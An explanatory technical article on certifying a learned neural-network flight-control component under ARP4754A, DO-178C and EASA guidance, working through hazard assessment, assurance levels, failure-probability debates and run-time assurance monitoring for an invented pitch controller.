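# Certifying a learned flight-control component under ARP4754A and DO-178C

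## What development assurance levels are and what they show

Development assurance is the part of aircraft certification that deals with design mistakes, as distinct from parts that wear out or break. Early in an aircraft's development, engineers work out how badly people could be hurt if each function went wrong, and assign the function a development assurance level (DAL) from A, the most rigorous, to E. The level determines how much planning, reviewing, testing and record-keeping the developers must do before an aviation authority will accept the result. The industry's guideline for assigning levels is ARP4754A, from the standards body SAE International. A companion document, DO-178C, lists the objectives for software at each level.

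ARP4754A and DO-178C date from around 2010 and assume that people write software line by line. An optimisation program instead sets a neural network's behaviour from example data, and nobody can say why a particular number inside the network has the value it does. This raises the question of whether such a component can hold a development assurance level.

The applicant (the company seeking the certificate) can assign a development assurance level to a neural network as it would to any other component, because the level depends on what a malfunction would do to the aeroplane, regardless of the technology used. However, some of the evidence required for that level, above all the recorded links from requirements down to code, cannot take its usual form for a neural network, so the applicant has to offer the authority something else in its place.

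### What the authority actually decides

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide whether an aeroplane complies with regulations, and a development assurance level is not a certification by itself. For large transport aeroplanes, the regulations are Part 25 of the US federal rules and its European counterpart, CS-25. Three paragraphs in them matter most to a component that moves a control surface.

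The broadest requirement is 25.1309. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* gives the European text, which says that equipment that affects safety must "perform as intended under the aeroplane operating and environmental conditions". More severe failure conditions must be rarer, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic one.

Paragraph 25.671 is the general rule for flight controls. Since EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* took effect in January 2020, the European version has required the flight control system to keep operating, respond appropriately to commands and not hinder recovery in any attitude the aeroplane could reach through operating or environmental conditions. This requirement is awkward for a learned component because it also applies outside the range of flight conditions covered by the training data. Paragraph 25.672 adds that the aeroplane must stay safely controllable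 after any single failure of a stability augmentation system or other automatic system.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024, rewrote the American sections 25.671 and 25.1309 and harmonised them with the European CS-25 as far as the agency could. A few differences remain.

The term "development assurance level" does not appear in CS 25.1309 or CS 25.671. The levels come from guidance on how to show compliance. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), advisory circular AC 20-174, recognises ARP4754A as an acceptable method and leaves applicants free to propose another. An applicant who chooses ARP4754A proposes the levels in its certification plan and justifies each one, and the FAA must agree to them. The FAA may also require more evidence or design changes if it learns that following the circular would not produce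 compliance in a given case. So a company could carry out every step of ARP4754A on a neural network and still have to give the FAA further evidence or change the design.

### From an aircraft function to a list of objectives

On a fly-by-wire transport aeroplane, for example, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the elevator. To assess the pitch-control function, safety engineers start with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), using the methods in ARP4761, the companion guideline on safety assessment. They list the ways the function could fail: no elevator command, a wrong command, or a wrong command that the crew fails to notice. They class each resulting failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the worst class sets the function's development assurance level (FDAL). If a wrong elevator command could destroy the aeroplane, the FDAL is A.

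The engineers then decide how the function will work by choosing its architecture, which is the set of sensors, computers, actuators and programs that will carry it out. They examine which of these would have to go wrong together to produce the failure condition, and use this to assign each piece of hardware or software an item development assurance level (IDAL). An item that could cause the failure condition alone takes the function's level. If several independent items would all have to go wrong, ARP4754A allows some of them a lower level, within limits.

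The IDAL then determines which objectives the item must meet. DO-178C lists the objectives for software, and DO-254 lists those for airborne electronic hardware. A neural network that runs as a program on a flight computer is software, so it falls under DO-178C. If the designers build the same network into a programmable logic chip, it falls under DO-254.

Designers also discover requirements that nobody foresaw at the start, such as a limit on how fast a command may change. They must pass these derived requirements back to the safety engineers, who check whether they alter the hazard assessment. At the end, a system safety assessment compares the system as built with the safety requirements from the early analysis.

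DO-178C gives the following totals.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a statement that the applicant must be able to support with evidence, such as that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Verification is independent when the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification, which includes reviews and analyses as well as tests. The others concern planning, development, configuration management, quality assurance and communication with the authority.

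The steps between the levels are uneven. Going from B to A adds only two objectives, both about how completely the tests account for the code, but raises the number that need independence from 18 to 30. Much of what a company pays for at level A is therefore checking by someone other than the developer. The step from D to C is much larger. It adds 36 objectives, most of them about low-level requirements, software design and source code, which hardly any level D objectives cover. This matters a good deal for a neural network, because its difficulties begin with the low-level requirements.

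### Why rigour stands in for a failure rate

Service records show how often hydraulic pumps of a given type fail, and an analyst can combine such rates into the probability of a failure condition per flight hour. Analysts have no comparable rate for software, because a program does not wear out. Given the same inputs in the same state, it produces the same output on its last flight as on its first. If it contains a mistake, every copy has it from the day of delivery, and the effect appears when the aircraft meets the inputs that trigger it. Running the program on three identical computers protects the aeroplane against a broken chip, but not against a mistake in the program.

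The FAA's main circular on 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), distinguishes failures from development errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation; it may cause a failure, but it does not count as one. By these definitions, a neural network that commands the wrong elevator angle while all the hardware works correctly is showing an error, not a failure.

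Engineers traditionally caught errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still considers this appropriate for simple systems with few functions. For highly integrated systems or complex functions, the FAA says exhaustive testing may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states of the system or because it would take too many tests. It therefore allows applicants to rely on development assurance, whose rigour depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be.

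The applicant's confidence in the software rests on the care taken in developing it. People wrote requirements, designed the software to meet them, had others check the design, and tested the result against the requirements, so a dangerous mistake is unlikely to remain. This process does not measure a failure rate, and DO-178C states that a software level does not imply one. Level A therefore does not mean one dangerous error in a billion flight hours, although the corresponding target for hardware failures is of that order.

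The obvious weak point in the argument is the step from a careful process to a small number of remaining errors. Engineers accept this step on judgement and on the service record of software built this way, but people wrote that software. It is reasonable to doubt that the same care justifies the same confidence when an optimiser has produced the result, and some engineers would prefer to bring back a numerical estimate of failure probability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes that the applicant assign the learned function a level in the ordinary way, follow a software process to match, and also estimate the function's probability of failure across its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. According to the paper, EASA regards such an estimate as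 necessary but not sufficient.

Their case is also much easier to support with statistics than a level A elevator command. Their runway detector does not move the controls, and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output. In their illustrative hazard table, a missed runway is a major failure condition, allowed once in 10,000 approaches.

### Which revision counts

ARP4754A is no longer the latest version. SAE International published revision B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, in December 2023, the same month as ARP4761A, the new revision of the safety assessment guideline. Much of the change is relocated material. The details of assigning FDALs and IDALs moved from ARP4754 to ARP4761A, the principles did not change, and the committee deferred larger changes to a future revision C. *Release of ARP4754B*, a blog post by the consultancy DMD Solutions, also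 lists some additions, including model-based safety analysis, analysis of cascading effects, more freedom in choosing verification methods and more emphasis on finding unintended behaviour.

In the scope of ARP4754B, SAE International refers the reader to separate documents for software, electronic hardware, integrated modular avionics, security and safety assessment, but lists none for machine learning. The documents on security and safety assessment could help someone certify a neural network, though only indirectly.

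SAE International published a supplement, *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (AIR4757), on 11 June 2026. It adds information on parts of revision B that companies may need clarified before applying them. Its recommendations have no regulatory force.

The authorities' guidance has not kept up with the standards body's revisions. In February 2026 the FAA still listed AC 20-174, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which names ARP4754A, as active. Yet the FAA's 2024 circular on 25.1309 cites ARP4754 and ARP4761 without revision letters and asks readers to use the latest version. An American applicant can find support for using either ARP4754A or the latest revision, and would do well to specify the choice in the certification plan, where the FAA must agree to it anyway.

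The 2021 wording of EASA's guidance on 25.1309 names ARP4754A under its joint designation with EUROCAE's ED-79A. EASA's *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023), which is Amendment 28 of CS-25, revised what that guidance says about development assurance. A European applicant therefore has to follow whichever amendment applies to its project. Which one applies makes little difference for a learned component, because the levels and the logic behind them are the same in both revisions.

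### Neural networks and the running example

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, made up of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, and adds another constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Nonlinear functions like this let the network fit complicated relationships, because without them any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

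Training is the search for good values of the weights and biases. In its simplest form, engineers collect examples that pair a set of inputs with the desired output. A program runs the network on the examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. It repeats this many thousands of times. Inference is the later use of the network to compute outputs from inputs, without changing the weights.

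*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) lists five things that determine what a network does: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the current input. If training and inference are both deterministic, only the input changes in flight. This would no longer hold if the network kept learning in service, and the aeroplane would be flying with a version nobody had verified.

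Consider now a learned controller for the pitch function. It is an invented illustration, and no one has flown it. The network takes eight inputs: the position of the pilot's stick in pitch, pitch attitude, pitch rate, angle of attack, vertical acceleration, airspeed, altitude and flap setting. It has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 64 ReLU units each, and one output, the elevator command, which it computes 50 times a second. Its developers trained it on the ground and froze it before the first flight. Written out, with x for the eight inputs and u for the command:

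h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
u = W₃h₂ + b₃

Each W is a table of weights and each b a list of biases, and their sizes follow from the layers they connect.

| Step | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 8 × 64 = 512 | 64 | 576 |
| First to second hidden layer | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 64 × 1 = 64 | 1 | 65 |
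| Whole network | 4,672 | 129 | 4,801 |

This network is tiny by machine-learning standards. Its parameters take up about 19 kilobytes at four bytes each, and computing each command takes 4,672 multiplications, one per weight, which a flight computer can easily do.

The program that performs those multiplications is short and ordinary. Engineers can write requirements for it, trace each line of code to a requirement, and test it to level A. But the same program would also run with any other 4,801 numbers, including a set that would crash the aeroplane. The controller's quality depends entirely on the parameters, so Gariel and colleagues rate a network's parameters as at least as important as the code that processes them.

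Durand and colleagues give three reasons why learned parameters are hard to trace. Networks often have millions of them, and different inputs activate different subsets. Their values come from data, whereas a conventional design would take them from physics or requirements. The intermediate layers also build representations that people cannot interpret.

The point about size matters much less with 4,801 parameters, which would fit on a few dozen printed pages, but the point about origin applies to a network of any size. In a conventional pitch control law, an engineer can say which requirement led to a given gain and what doubling it would do. Nobody can do that for a single weight in the network, which comes only from a data set and a training run. Durand and colleagues conclude that the data would have to map to the requirements.

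## Assessing the hazards of a learned flight controller

The functional hazard assessment for the learned controller covers only the pitch-control function and the effects when it goes wrong, so it does not use the controller's 4,801 parameters. The FAA points out that failure conditions at aeroplane level do not depend on how designers implement a function or on the system's architecture. A team that has assessed a conventional pitch control law can therefore assess a learned one on the same worksheet.

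### Severity classes and probability targets

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits how often a condition of each class may occur. The last column lists the development assurance level for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None | E |
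| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

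The limits are orders of magnitude for an average, which is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The applicant does not need to calculate anything for minor conditions. If a condition matters only in one phase, such as landing, the limit applies per flight, and the applicant may not average the risk over hours of cruise.

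The figure of 10⁻⁹ derives from a 1960s estimate of accident rates. While certifying Concorde, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The authority later assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA still uses this figure, but only for contributors to a hazard that are "statistically controllable", and it does not accept the number alone as proof of compliance.

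### The worked assessment

The table below applies these definitions to the invented aeroplane. It assumes that when the learned controller disengages, the flight computer reverts to a simpler, conventional control law and warns the crew. The severities are illustrative. A real applicant would support its own with simulator and flight tests and agree them early with the authority.

| Failure condition | Worst phase | Effect | Severity | Target per flight hour | FDAL required |
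|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong elevator command that nobody detects | Take-off, approach, landing | The aeroplane pitches against the pilot's intention, with too little height to recover | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Oscillating command | Fast climb, descent, approach | Repeated pitching injures people without seat belts and overloads the crew | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Loss of the function, with reversion to the simpler law | Approach | The crew flies on with more work and fewer automatic protections | Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
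| Wrong command only in rare conditions | Whichever phase brings the conditions | As for the undetected wrong command, while the conditions last | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The function takes the highest level in the table, so pitch control has an FDAL of A. Two of the less severe classifications depend on assumptions. An oscillation is classed as hazardous on the assumption that the structure can withstand it, and one that could break the tail would be catastrophic. Loss of the function is classed as major only because another control law can take over.

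The severity of a failure condition does not depend on how rare its circumstances are, because the people on board are no safer once those circumstances arise. Yet people are most tempted to downgrade failure conditions that are confined to rare circumstances. Rarity can count only towards the probability, and the FAA restricts even that. For flying conditions the aeroplane is designed for, such as low cloud, the applicant should normally assume a probability of 1. A lower value must come from the FAA's list of accepted probabilities or from statistically valid data.

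Suppose such data show that a certain combination of ice, flap setting and low speed occurs once in 10,000 flight hours. The controller may then give a wrong command in at most one of 100,000 encounters, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹. The applicant cannot use the controller's average error rate as the second factor, because that would treat the error and the condition as independent. A learned controller is more likely to be wrong in rare conditions because its training data contained few examples of them.

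Every entry in the table would be the same for a conventional control law. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to neural networks, in an ARP4761 hazard assessment of a hypothetical system that keeps an aeroplane on the runway centreline after touchdown. The networks estimate the aeroplane's position and heading from camera images, and a flight management system uses the estimates to steer. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, did this research for the FAA, but it does not represent FAA policy. They assumed level A from the start to test their assurance method on a hard case, and their worksheet supports that level by classifying both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. Loss is more severe there than in the pitch example because the aeroplane cannot then complete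 a safe landing.

### What a learned component adds

Once the engineers know the effects, they look for causes. A processor fault, a stuck sensor or a coding mistake can make a learned controller, like a conventional one, command the wrong elevator angle. A trained network can also do this when every part works and the code has no mistakes. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on networks trained offline and then frozen, calls for evidence of how a network handles inputs absent from its training, disturbed inputs and unexpected inputs. It leaves open how much evidence each level of criticality needs.

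**Inputs outside the ODD.** If the training data for the pitch controller stop at an angle of attack of 12 degrees and a gust takes the aeroplane to 16, the network still returns a command, as it would for any eight input values. Far enough beyond the data, the output of a ReLU network continues in a straight line, with a slope that has not been checked against any training example. EASA's *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 (2024), which sets out the agency's expectations for machine learning in aviation, asks for a monitor that detects such inputs and for functions that keep the aeroplane safe when they occur.

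EASA considers monitoring relatively simple when a network has few inputs. This holds for checking each input's range, but less so for checking combinations, because all eight values can lie within their own ranges and still form a combination that never appeared in training.

A monitor that trips and hands control to the simpler law turns an undetected wrong command into a loss of function, which is major instead of catastrophic. However, every trip, including a false one, counts towards the limit of 10⁻⁵, and the simpler law must take over in the same unusual conditions that tripped the monitor.

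A silent error inside the ODD is a wrong command produced from ordinary inputs, so monitoring the inputs does not help. Paul and colleagues consider it acceptable for a neural network to occasionally give a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen input, but they still class such an error as a failure condition of the component because it can contribute to a catastrophe at a higher level of the system. A single network has nothing to check its answer against, so they used three, each with its own camera, and required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

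That requirement does not cover two networks that produce the same wrong output. Three identical copies of the pitch controller fed by the same sensors would be worse, because their outputs would never differ. EASA therefore wants applicants who rely on redundancy to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

**Sensitivity to small input changes.** For any given input, some of the 128 hidden units output zero and the rest pass their sums on unchanged. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network is a straight-line formula, and the change in the command per unit change in each input is

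slope = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

where D₁ and D₂ are tables of ones and zeros that switch off the inactive units. Ordinary training penalises wrong commands at the examples and puts no direct limit on these slopes. If the slope for angle of attack were 4, sensor noise of a quarter of a degree would move the elevator by a full degree, up to 50 times a second. This is one way to reach the oscillating command in the hazard table. Paul and colleagues list the equivalent for images, a network that gives wrong answers when noise, tilt or stretching slightly distorts the picture. Their remedy is a derived requirement to include all known variations of this kind in the training data, though they did not assess how good a requirement it is.

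The inputs a learned flight controller receives in service can differ from its training data because sensors age, maintenance crews replace them with slightly different models, and a simulator never matches the aeroplane exactly. Paul and colleagues show how large the effect of such a shift can be, using images from a flight simulator with a model of a Cessna 208B at one airport. A network trained on morning images had a squared error of 2.3 on other morning images and 103.4 on night images. A network trained on all four conditions (morning, afternoon, overcast and night) had an error of 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 otherwise. Broader training data removed most of the night-time error, but it was still several times higher than the error in other conditions, a difference that an average over all conditions would partly hide.

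Because a shift may begin after certification, EASA asks the applicant to decide in advance which data to record in service. The applicant should also set thresholds for detecting when the design assumptions no longer hold.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of these errors come from missing knowledge that more data could supply, and others from randomness that more data would not remove. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* explains the difference with a coin. Someone handed an unfamiliar coin does not know its probability of landing heads. This uncertainty is epistemic, and tossing the coin many times or learning how it was made reduces it. Even someone who knows the probability exactly cannot predict the next toss, and this uncertainty is aleatory.

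EASA calls a trained network's uncertainty epistemic when the training data do not adequately cover the ODD or when the ODD needs refinement. Aleatory uncertainty comes from sensor noise, errors in data collection and unreliable labels. In the pitch example, the uncertainty from a lack of recordings with ice on the wing is epistemic, and the uncertainty from the jitter of the angle-of-attack vane in turbulence is aleatory.

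The two can be hard to separate in practice. The runway network trained only on night images had an error of 21.6 at night, against 15.7 for the network trained on everything. At least part of its error must have been epistemic, since different training data reduced it. The rest might come from information missing from dark images or from data nobody has collected yet, and we cannot tell which from the test results.

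EASA treats epistemic and aleatory uncertainty differently. It expects learning assurance, the planned control of data and training, to address epistemic uncertainty. For aleatory uncertainty, the applicant must list the sources, reduce them as far as practical and assess their effect on the system. If the safety assessment is quantitative, it must also account for them without compromising safety. An estimated failure probability can therefore be conservative about noise and still depend entirely on the claim that the data covered the ODD.

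### EASA's steps for machine learning

EASA keeps the usual sequence of hazard assessment, safety objectives, preliminary architecture and assignment of levels. It then has the applicant define performance metrics, analyse inputs outside the ODD, classify uncertainties and identify the failure modes of the machine-learning constituent. The methods, numbered MOC-SA-01-2 to MOC-SA-01-8, are "anticipated" means of compliance, which EASA published as early guidance before formal rules. The agency has since put proposed specifications out for comment, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

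The most demanding methods link test performance to the probability of each failure mode. EASA gives a nine-step example, which would apply to the pitch controller as follows. The figures are invented.

1. The engineers describe the eight inputs, the elevator command, and any conventional processing before and after the network.
2. They list failure modes, such as a command more than 2 degrees from the correct one.
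3. They choose a metric that matches the failure mode, here the share of commands with such an error, and set a provisional threshold.
4. They work out how the metric translates into a probability of the failure mode.
5. They estimate the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the data used to build the network and the expected error on new data of the same kind, and add a margin for it.
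6. They recalculate the probability with the margin.
7. They work out how later processing, such as a limit on how fast the elevator may move, changes the probability.
8. They study the cases with large errors, look for regions of the ODD where these gather, and plan mitigations.
9. They derive safety requirements from the results.

Suppose one command in a million is wrong on the data used to build the network, and a mathematical bound limits the generalisation gap to one in 10,000. The expected error on new data could then be

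E_out ≤ E_in + gap = 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴

The controller issues 180,000 commands an hour, so an error bound of 10⁻⁴ per command permits about 18 wrong commands an hour. Reducing the expected number to 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an error rate below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per command. When the gap is this large, EASA suggests seeking a tighter bound by constraining the training further, or changing the system around the network.

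The result also depends heavily on the translation in the fourth step. One wrong command lasts a fiftieth of a second and barely moves a transport aeroplane. The danger is a run of wrong commands, which occurs because successive inputs are nearly identical. A better metric would count the errors per flight that last at least, say, half a second.

The bounds are also limited because they concern averages over all inputs, as EASA notes. A controller could meet a strict limit on average error and still be wrong every time in one rare region of the ODD. This failure is the last condition in the hazard table. The eighth step studies large errors to find such regions, but it can only find those that the data contain.

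### The dispute over a failure probability for software

EASA's approach is hard to reconcile with conventional practice, which the agency describes in the same chapter. It writes that the reliability of software "is not quantified per se", and that analysts calculate probabilities only for the hardware and for the data that reach the program. Yet in a footnote, EASA asks for metrics that yield "empirical probabilities of each failure mode" of the machine-learning constituent. In another, it acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

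The best argument for assigning a network a failure probability is that its developers usually know it makes errors. When testers find a wrong output from a conventional program, a programmer corrects the mistake, but developers of a network stop training while some measured error remains. An analyst who leaves that error out of the calculation in effect treats it as zero, which contradicts the test results. EASA asks for such numbers, and Paul and colleagues also list among their open questions how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor.

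Conventional software has arguably always had an implicit failure probability. A program is deterministic, but the situations it meets in service vary, so it makes sense to ask how often one will trigger a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that software assurance supports a low failure probability indirectly, because reviews and analyses give confidence that faults are rare. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that no dangerous fault remains, and believes that any remaining fault would cause a failure at most once in 10,000 hours. The assessor's probability of a dangerous failure is then at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. On this view, EASA is only asking for an existing judgement to be made explicit.

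The opposing case starts from the aviation industry's own experience. The committee behind DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, tried to develop numerical requirements for software errors but gave up because it could not trust the results of existing methods enough, according to a passage reproduced in the mailing-list post *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*. DO-178B still allowed an applicant to propose a software reliability model if the authority agreed, but DO-178C dropped that permission.

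The main obstacle is measuring the controller's failure probability. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about 10⁻⁴ failures per demand (each time the software has to act), whereas demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would take about 114,000 years. Random testing also assumes that test situations occur in the same proportions as in service. If conditions shift, that assumption fails, but the calculated number stays the same. An applicant who multiplies such an estimate by hardware failure rates gets a result that looks precise, but its weakest factor is a guess about how well the test data match service conditions.

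These objections are strongest at level A. A measured error rate can show that the pitch controller misses the 10⁻⁹ target, as it did with the invented figures, but no feasible measurement can show that the controller meets it. At level C or D, the estimate can be stronger evidence. Random testing can just about measure the error rate of a runway detector that may miss one runway in 10,000 approaches, like the one Durand and colleagues describe.

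EASA says in its concept paper that it will initially accept only machine-learning constituents that contain no items at IDAL A or B, which limits its method to the lower levels for now. It also does not allow the level of items inside a constituent to be reduced. The learned controller can cause an undetected wrong elevator command by itself, so it is a level A item. EASA would not accept it under this guidance, however good its metrics, unless the applicant changed the architecture so that the network could be assigned a lower level.

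## Dividing the function so that the learned part can hold a lower level

To get the learned controller below level A, the applicant has to redesign the system so that an error in the network no longer reaches the elevator unchecked. ARP4754A's rules for independent items make this possible. Engineers have long used these rules for conventional equipment, and they probably offer the best chance of using a neural network to control a transport aeroplane's elevator.

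### The assignment rules

A functional failure set is the group of functions or items that must all go wrong to produce a given failure condition. The learned controller is a set on its own if a wrong command from it is enough to fly the aeroplane into the ground. Adding a monitor to check the controller makes it a set of two, because the monitor would also have to miss the error.

Beland (2008) explained the rules to an FAA conference in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, while the committee was still drafting ARP4754A. The draft used other names for FDAL and IDAL, but the two options below are the ones in the published guideline.

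| Failure condition | Single member, or members that are not independent | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others no lower than C | Two members at B, the others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others no lower than D | Two members at C, the others no lower than D |
| Major | C | One member at C | Two members at D |

Level C is the minimum for the other members. Each must take a higher level if an error in it could by itself have an effect severe enough to require one, in any failure condition it contributes to.

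ARP4754A requires the applicant to stay in the same row of the table, however many times it divides the function. A catastrophic failure condition therefore always needs one member at level A or two at level B. This rule stops an applicant from reasoning that if two Bs make an A, and two Cs make a B, then four Cs make an A. Beland jokingly called this reasoning "DALgebra", and the authorities' software specialists had raised the four-Cs problem in their comments on the draft. Beland also warned that two level B items do not easily make a level A function, since developers must still specify and integrate the whole function at level A.

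A real aircraft has many overlapping failure sets, and an item's level must meet the requirements of every set that includes it. In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin formalised the allocation rules and built a tool that safety specialists can use to check or optimise an allocation.

### The independence that the rules require

Both options require the members to be independent, and ARP4754A defines two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the members have different functions and different requirements, so that one wrong or misread requirement cannot cause errors in both. Item development independence means they have different designs, so that a design mistake, a flaw in a programming language or a faulty development tool does not affect both. Installing equipment in separate places or carrying several copies does not change the levels.

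The applicant needs functional independence to give two functions different FDALs, and item development independence to give two items different IDALs. With neither, every function and item that contributes to the failure condition takes the level of that condition. If two independent functions share an item, the shared item also takes that level. If independent items carry out a single function, the function keeps that level and only the items' levels can differ.

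The pitch example is best treated as one function with independent items. The learned controller and the backup controller both turn the pilot's stick movement into an elevator command, so it would be hard to argue that they perform different functions. The FDAL therefore stays at A. The team must write and check the system requirements for pitch control with level A rigour, including those it allocates to the network, even if the network is a level C item.

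Using the same simulator to generate the training data and set the monitor's limits can undermine item development independence, even though an optimiser produced the network's parameters and programmers wrote the backup. If the simulator's aerodynamic model overstates the lift of an iced wing, the network will fly too slowly in ice and the monitor will accept the speed. The applicant would have to set the limits from another source, such as flight-test measurements. Shared hardware raises a similar problem. Beland cautions that independent functions running on computers or networks of the same commercial design need careful consideration at level A.

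### Levels for the parts of the pitch controller

The invented system now has four items. The learned controller computes the normal elevator command. A conventional monitor checks the aeroplane 50 times a second, and a switch selects which command reaches the elevator. The backup controller is the simpler control law the flight computer reverts to.

| Item | Effect of an error in this item alone | IDAL |
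|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | The monitor trips and the backup takes over, which is major | C |
| Monitor | A false trip is major; a missed error is catastrophic if the network is also wrong | A |
| Switch | A wrong command may reach the elevator, which is catastrophic | A |
| Backup controller | A wrong command reaches the elevator once the backup is engaged, which is catastrophic | A |

This is option 1. Option 2 would put both the network and the monitor at level B, which would not help the applicant while EASA does not accept learned items at that level.

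The network can hold level C only if the monitor detects every network error that could cause a failure condition worse than major. For example, the hazard assessment classed an oscillating command as hazardous. If the monitor checked only for excessive angle of attack or load, the network could shake the aeroplane without crossing either limit. An error in the network alone could then cause a hazardous condition, so the network would need level B. The monitor must therefore detect oscillation as well.

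The applicant's engineers largely decide how best to draw such boundaries. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) observes that the aviation literature contains relatively little about how architectural choices affect the allocation of safety requirements or how easy a system is to assure.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Its best-known predecessor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a working system without having to trust it. A decision module switched to a simple, well-understood controller if the new software brought the system close to an unsafe state.

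In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published a version for aviation, F3269, which describes how to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain a "complex function", which may be a neural network. A monitor watches the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions take over when needed. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the aim is a standard good enough for the FAA to let a manufacturer change the complex function after certification without recertifying the aircraft. ASTM wrote the 2017 edition for drones, so an applicant with a passenger aeroplane could use its method only with the authority's agreement.

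Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) fitted the pattern into ARP4754A in a study for NASA and the FAA, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*. They assign the monitor, switch and conventional controller the level that the failure condition requires, and the complex controller a lower level or none. They call the conventional controller the primary system, even if it hardly ever flies the aircraft, because the applicant relies on it to show compliance. As a precedent, they cite FAA guidance for small aeroplanes in which electronic brakes do most of the braking but the mechanical brakes that back them up count as primary.

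In the pitch example, each cycle of a fiftieth of a second would run as follows.

1. The sensors send the aeroplane's state to the monitor and both controllers.
2. Both controllers compute an elevator command. The backup runs all the time so that it is ready to take over.
3. The monitor checks whether the aeroplane is far enough from danger to let the network continue.
4. If it is, the switch passes the network's command to the elevator. Otherwise it passes the backup's command and alerts the crew.
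5. After a handover, the backup flies the aeroplane to a steady, safe condition and keeps control until some stated condition for returning it is met.

The third step is difficult because an aeroplane has momentum and the backup needs time, so a monitor that waits for an unsafe state acts too late. Peterson and colleagues solve this with three nested regions of states.

- **Type I** contains the states that engineers define as safe, with a margin for errors in models and measurements. The aeroplane must never leave it.
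- **Type II** contains the states from which the backup, if engaged immediately, can bring the aeroplane to a chosen set of stable states Q within a time T, without leaving Type I on the way.
- **Type III** contains the states from which the aeroplane will still be in Type II after a short time τ, whatever the main controller commands in that time.

The time τ must be longer than the interval between two checks. The monitor leaves the network in control while the aeroplane is in Type III and switches to the backup at the first check that shows it outside. At worst, the aeroplane has left Type III since the previous check but is still in Type II, so the backup can recover.

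Type III allows for every command the network could give, including full nose-down elevator, so engineers can calculate the boundary without understanding the network's 4,801 parameters. They do need an accurate model of the aeroplane and the backup. They can also add monitors elsewhere, and Cofer lists checks on the network's inputs, its internal patterns of activity, its outputs and the state of the aircraft.

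### A demonstration on the taxiway

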